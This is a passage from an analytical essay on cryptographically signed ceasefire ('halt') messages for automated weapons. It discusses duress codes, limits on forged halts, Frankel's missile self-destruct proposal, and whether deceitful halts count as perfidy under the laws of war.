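A duress code, like the distress codes that CATALINK's designers suggested, could warn B that mutineers had forced A's officers to sign. An officer under threat would enter a different password, and the device would add a hidden mark to an otherwise normal halt message. A and B would compute the mark with a shared secret key, so it would look random to everyone else.

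As London's handling of Lauwers showed, a warning is useless if the receiver is used to seeing it sent by mistake. Suppose captors force one halt in 1,000, and nervous officers accidentally enter the duress password in one in 100 of the rest. Out of 100,000 halts, 100 warnings would be real and about 1,000 would be accidental. An officer at B's gateway who saw that only one warning in 11 was real might soon ignore them all.

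Having several officers sign can make the warning more reliable. If three sign separately and B reacts only when at least two give the code, independent mistakes would cause about 30 false warnings in 100,000 halts. Roughly three in four warnings would then be real, provided that officers held hostage always remembered to give the code.

Duress codes also require A to tell its enemy, B, how its officers signal for help. B could later ignore a genuine halt and claim that the message contained the code, and no neutral government could check that claim without the shared key. Drones should not carry a shared key, so only a gateway can check for the code.

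### Limiting what a false halt can do

B can also assume that some false halts will succeed and limit the harm they do. For sector 4, B's equipment might accept no more than three halts a day, at least four hours apart and each lasting at most 20 minutes. Someone with A's key could then silence the sector for up to an hour a day, or about 4% of the time.

Each limit closes off a different use of a stolen key:

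- Length limits how far an attacker can advance. Vehicles moving at 30 kilometres an hour cover 10 kilometres in 20 minutes but only one kilometre in two.
- Area stops a thief from opening a wide gap. B might refuse to halt two neighbouring sectors at once.
- Frequency prevents a thief from joining three short halts into one long one. B should count halts by sector, because a thief with two keys could otherwise double the allowance.

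B can also leave some guns active along the boundary of the sector to fire at anything that crosses it. Both sides have to agree on this beforehand, or A may take the firing for a violation.

Limits can cause missed halts, because a thief could use up the day's allowance and leave B's equipment refusing A's genuine request. B should therefore pass any halt beyond the limits to an officer instead of discarding it. A may also need a longer pause, for example to bring out wounded soldiers. The two states could ask for more proof as the possible harm grows:

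| Halt | Who signs in A | Who accepts in B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes in one sector | One officer | The gateway, automatically |
| 20 minutes in one sector | Two of five officers | A duty officer |
| 6 hours along the whole front | Three of five officers and the leadership | The government |

Most forgers could then obtain only a short, local pause, and a quick request to end an accidental clash would not have to wait for a president.

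### Destroying missiles after launch

The closest parallel that an engineer has worked out in detail is a system that lets a country destroy its own nuclear missiles after an accidental or unauthorized launch. A 1971 agreement obliges Washington and Moscow to make every effort to render harmless or destroy a weapon in such an accident. But Frankel (1990) pointed out in *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction* that the United States had never deployed a way to do this. American missiles on test flights usually carried a charge that an officer could set off by radio. Amida's *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight* quotes the writer Eric Schlosser, who reported that Strategic Air Command refused to put such charges on operational missiles in case the Soviets found a way to detonate them all in flight.

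Frankel, a physicist at the University of Pennsylvania, proposed giving each missile a random destruct code and took the possible thefts one at a time:

1. An enemy might guess the code. With 32 bits there are about 4.3 billion possibilities, so even 100 attempts would have only one chance in 43 million.
2. An enemy might intercept a new code on its way to the control centre. A one-time key would hide it, as on the hotline.
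3. A spy might copy the codes. The government could store them in groups at separate sites, so that no single theft exposed most of the missiles, and split each code so that several centres had to combine their parts.
4. If all this failed, the government could send a second code that permanently switched off a missile's destruct receiver. It would do so once it had irrevocably decided to attack.

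Frankel conceded that nothing could reduce the risk of espionage to zero. He quoted McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser, as saying that the president "would want to be told that there is no risk". The United States is not known to have adopted the proposal.

B faces a harder version of the custody problem because its guns would respond to a key that A guards. Frankel's missiles responded only to their own government, which could guard the codes itself. But B's guns can start firing again after 20 minutes, whereas a government cannot recover a missile it has destroyed. B can therefore accept a higher risk of theft than a president would accept for nuclear missiles.

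Frankel's off switch might also suit B. Before an offensive, B could turn off automatic acceptance and have an officer review every halt message. But B would then be slowest to respond just when A was most anxious to stop the fighting.

### When State A's government is lying

In autumn 1967 the Vietnamese communists announced a seven-day truce for the coming Tet holiday, then attacked more than 100 towns and cities on 30 and 31 January 1968. About half of South Vietnam's soldiers were on leave. The announcement was authentic, so checking a signature could not have exposed the deception. B's only technical protection against such a trick is to limit each halt and watch what A's forces do.

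The laws of war permit some deception but not deceitful halts, at least in the clearest cases. The Hague Regulations, annexed to the *Convention Respecting the Laws and Customs of War on Land* (1907), allow ruses but prohibit treacherous killing and improper use of a flag of truce. They protect a person who approaches with a white flag and whom one side has authorized to talk to the other, but the enemy commander does not always have to receive that person.

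The regulations also define an armistice as a suspension of military operations by mutual agreement. It may be local, covering only certain forces within a fixed radius, and the two sides must notify the authorities and troops "officially and in good time". After a serious violation, the other side may denounce the armistice and, in urgent cases, resume fighting immediately. A 20-minute halt in sector 4 fits this description fairly well.

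Article 37 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, prohibits killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by perfidy. Perfidy means leading the enemy to believe that the laws of war entitle it to protection or oblige it to give protection, while intending to betray that belief. Article 38 prohibits deliberate misuse of the flag of truce and other internationally recognized protective signs and signals. Unlike Article 37, it applies even if nobody is killed, injured or captured. *Treachery and Perfidy*, a US Army training text, gives the example of raising the flag to gain time for reinforcements.

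Rule 64 in Henckaerts's *Study on customary international humanitarian law* fits a deceitful halt more closely. It forbids a state to agree to a pause in the fighting while planning a surprise attack on an enemy who trusts that pause. The study lists rules that bind all states, whether or not they have signed a treaty.

### Does the law cover an electronic halt?

None of these rules mentions a signed message between machines, but they can be read as covering one. Rule 66 lets commanders contact the enemy by any means, provided they do so in good faith. *Treaties for Armed Conflict* notes that under customary law an agreement between states requires a meeting of minds but need not be in writing. Radio has been used to end a war before. *Surrender on the Air* describes how, in August 1945, American operators in Manila broke into Tokyo's radio traffic with Geneva and Singapore to reach the Japanese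 government. An older US Army manual treated it as treacherous to tell the enemy falsely that an armistice existed. On this reading, A's signed halt and B's signed acknowledgement form a local armistice, and planning to attack during it violates Rule 64.

On the narrower reading of the same words, a halt is only a request until B accepts it, and if B's gateway accepts automatically, it is unclear who has agreed. It is doubtful that even the Tet truce was an agreement, because the communists and South Vietnam each announced their own, with different dates. A data message is not a white flag, and states have not yet recognized any electronic signal for a truce. A might therefore argue that its halt was misinformation, which is a lawful ruse.

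Perfidy is even harder to establish when machines do the fighting. CCDCOE's *Perfidy and ruses of war*, part of a legal guide from a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre, lists four conditions. The protection involved must come from the laws of war, the deceiver must invite the enemy to rely on it, the deceiver must intend to betray that trust, and the enemy must die or suffer injury as a result. States disagree on whether capture also counts under customary law. Damage to property alone does not count, so A would not commit perfidy if it used a false halt to destroy 50 unmanned guns without hurting anyone. It could still violate Rule 64, which does not require a death.

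The International Criminal Court's version of the crime covers only treacherous killing and wounding, and Case Matrix Network found no international case law on it.

Whether the deceit is lawful also depends on whose message the deceiver imitates. The RAF's false controllers were probably a lawful ruse, because they posed as the pilots' own controllers and promised nobody protection. CCDCOE's *Scenario 15* describes a modern equivalent, in which State A alters State B's map of its own forces so that B's pilots call off an attack. Forging a stop order from B's command would be a similar trick. But if a third country at war with B forged a halt message from A, it would be inviting B to rely on a truce. That looks more like perfidy, though Rule 64 fits poorly because A never agreed to anything.

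Under the 1907 convention, a state is responsible for everything members of its armed forces do, and may have to pay compensation. If a disloyal colonel in A sent a false halt and A's troops killed B's soldiers during it, B could claim compensation from A even if A's government had not known about the plan. If private persons violate an armistice on their own initiative, however, the injured side may demand only their punishment and, if necessary, compensation.

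The broader reading seems stronger when an officer in B accepted the halt and A had planned the attack beforehand, and weaker when B's gateway answered automatically. The two states can remove most of this doubt by agreeing in writing beforehand that a signed halt and a signed acknowledgement make a local armistice, even if a machine sends the acknowledgement. They should also settle whether troops may reload or move during the armistice. According to Crimes of War, an armistice needs enough time for word to reach outposts that might otherwise break it unwittingly, so the states should agree that 30 seconds' notice is enough for units with automated receivers.

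The same rules bind B. If B suspected that mutineers had forced A's officers to sign, it should refuse the halt. Rule 64 forbids B to pretend to accept the halt and then attack A's troops while they hold their fire. Once a halt has expired, though, either side may attack without warning. The U.S. Army's *FM 6-27* (2019) states that surprise attacks on enemy combatants are lawful in themselves.

A signed halt would help B prove to a court or a neutral government what A had promised, but it would not prove that A already meant to break the promise when it signed. A could answer that a local unit had disobeyed, or that someone had sent the halt with a stolen key.
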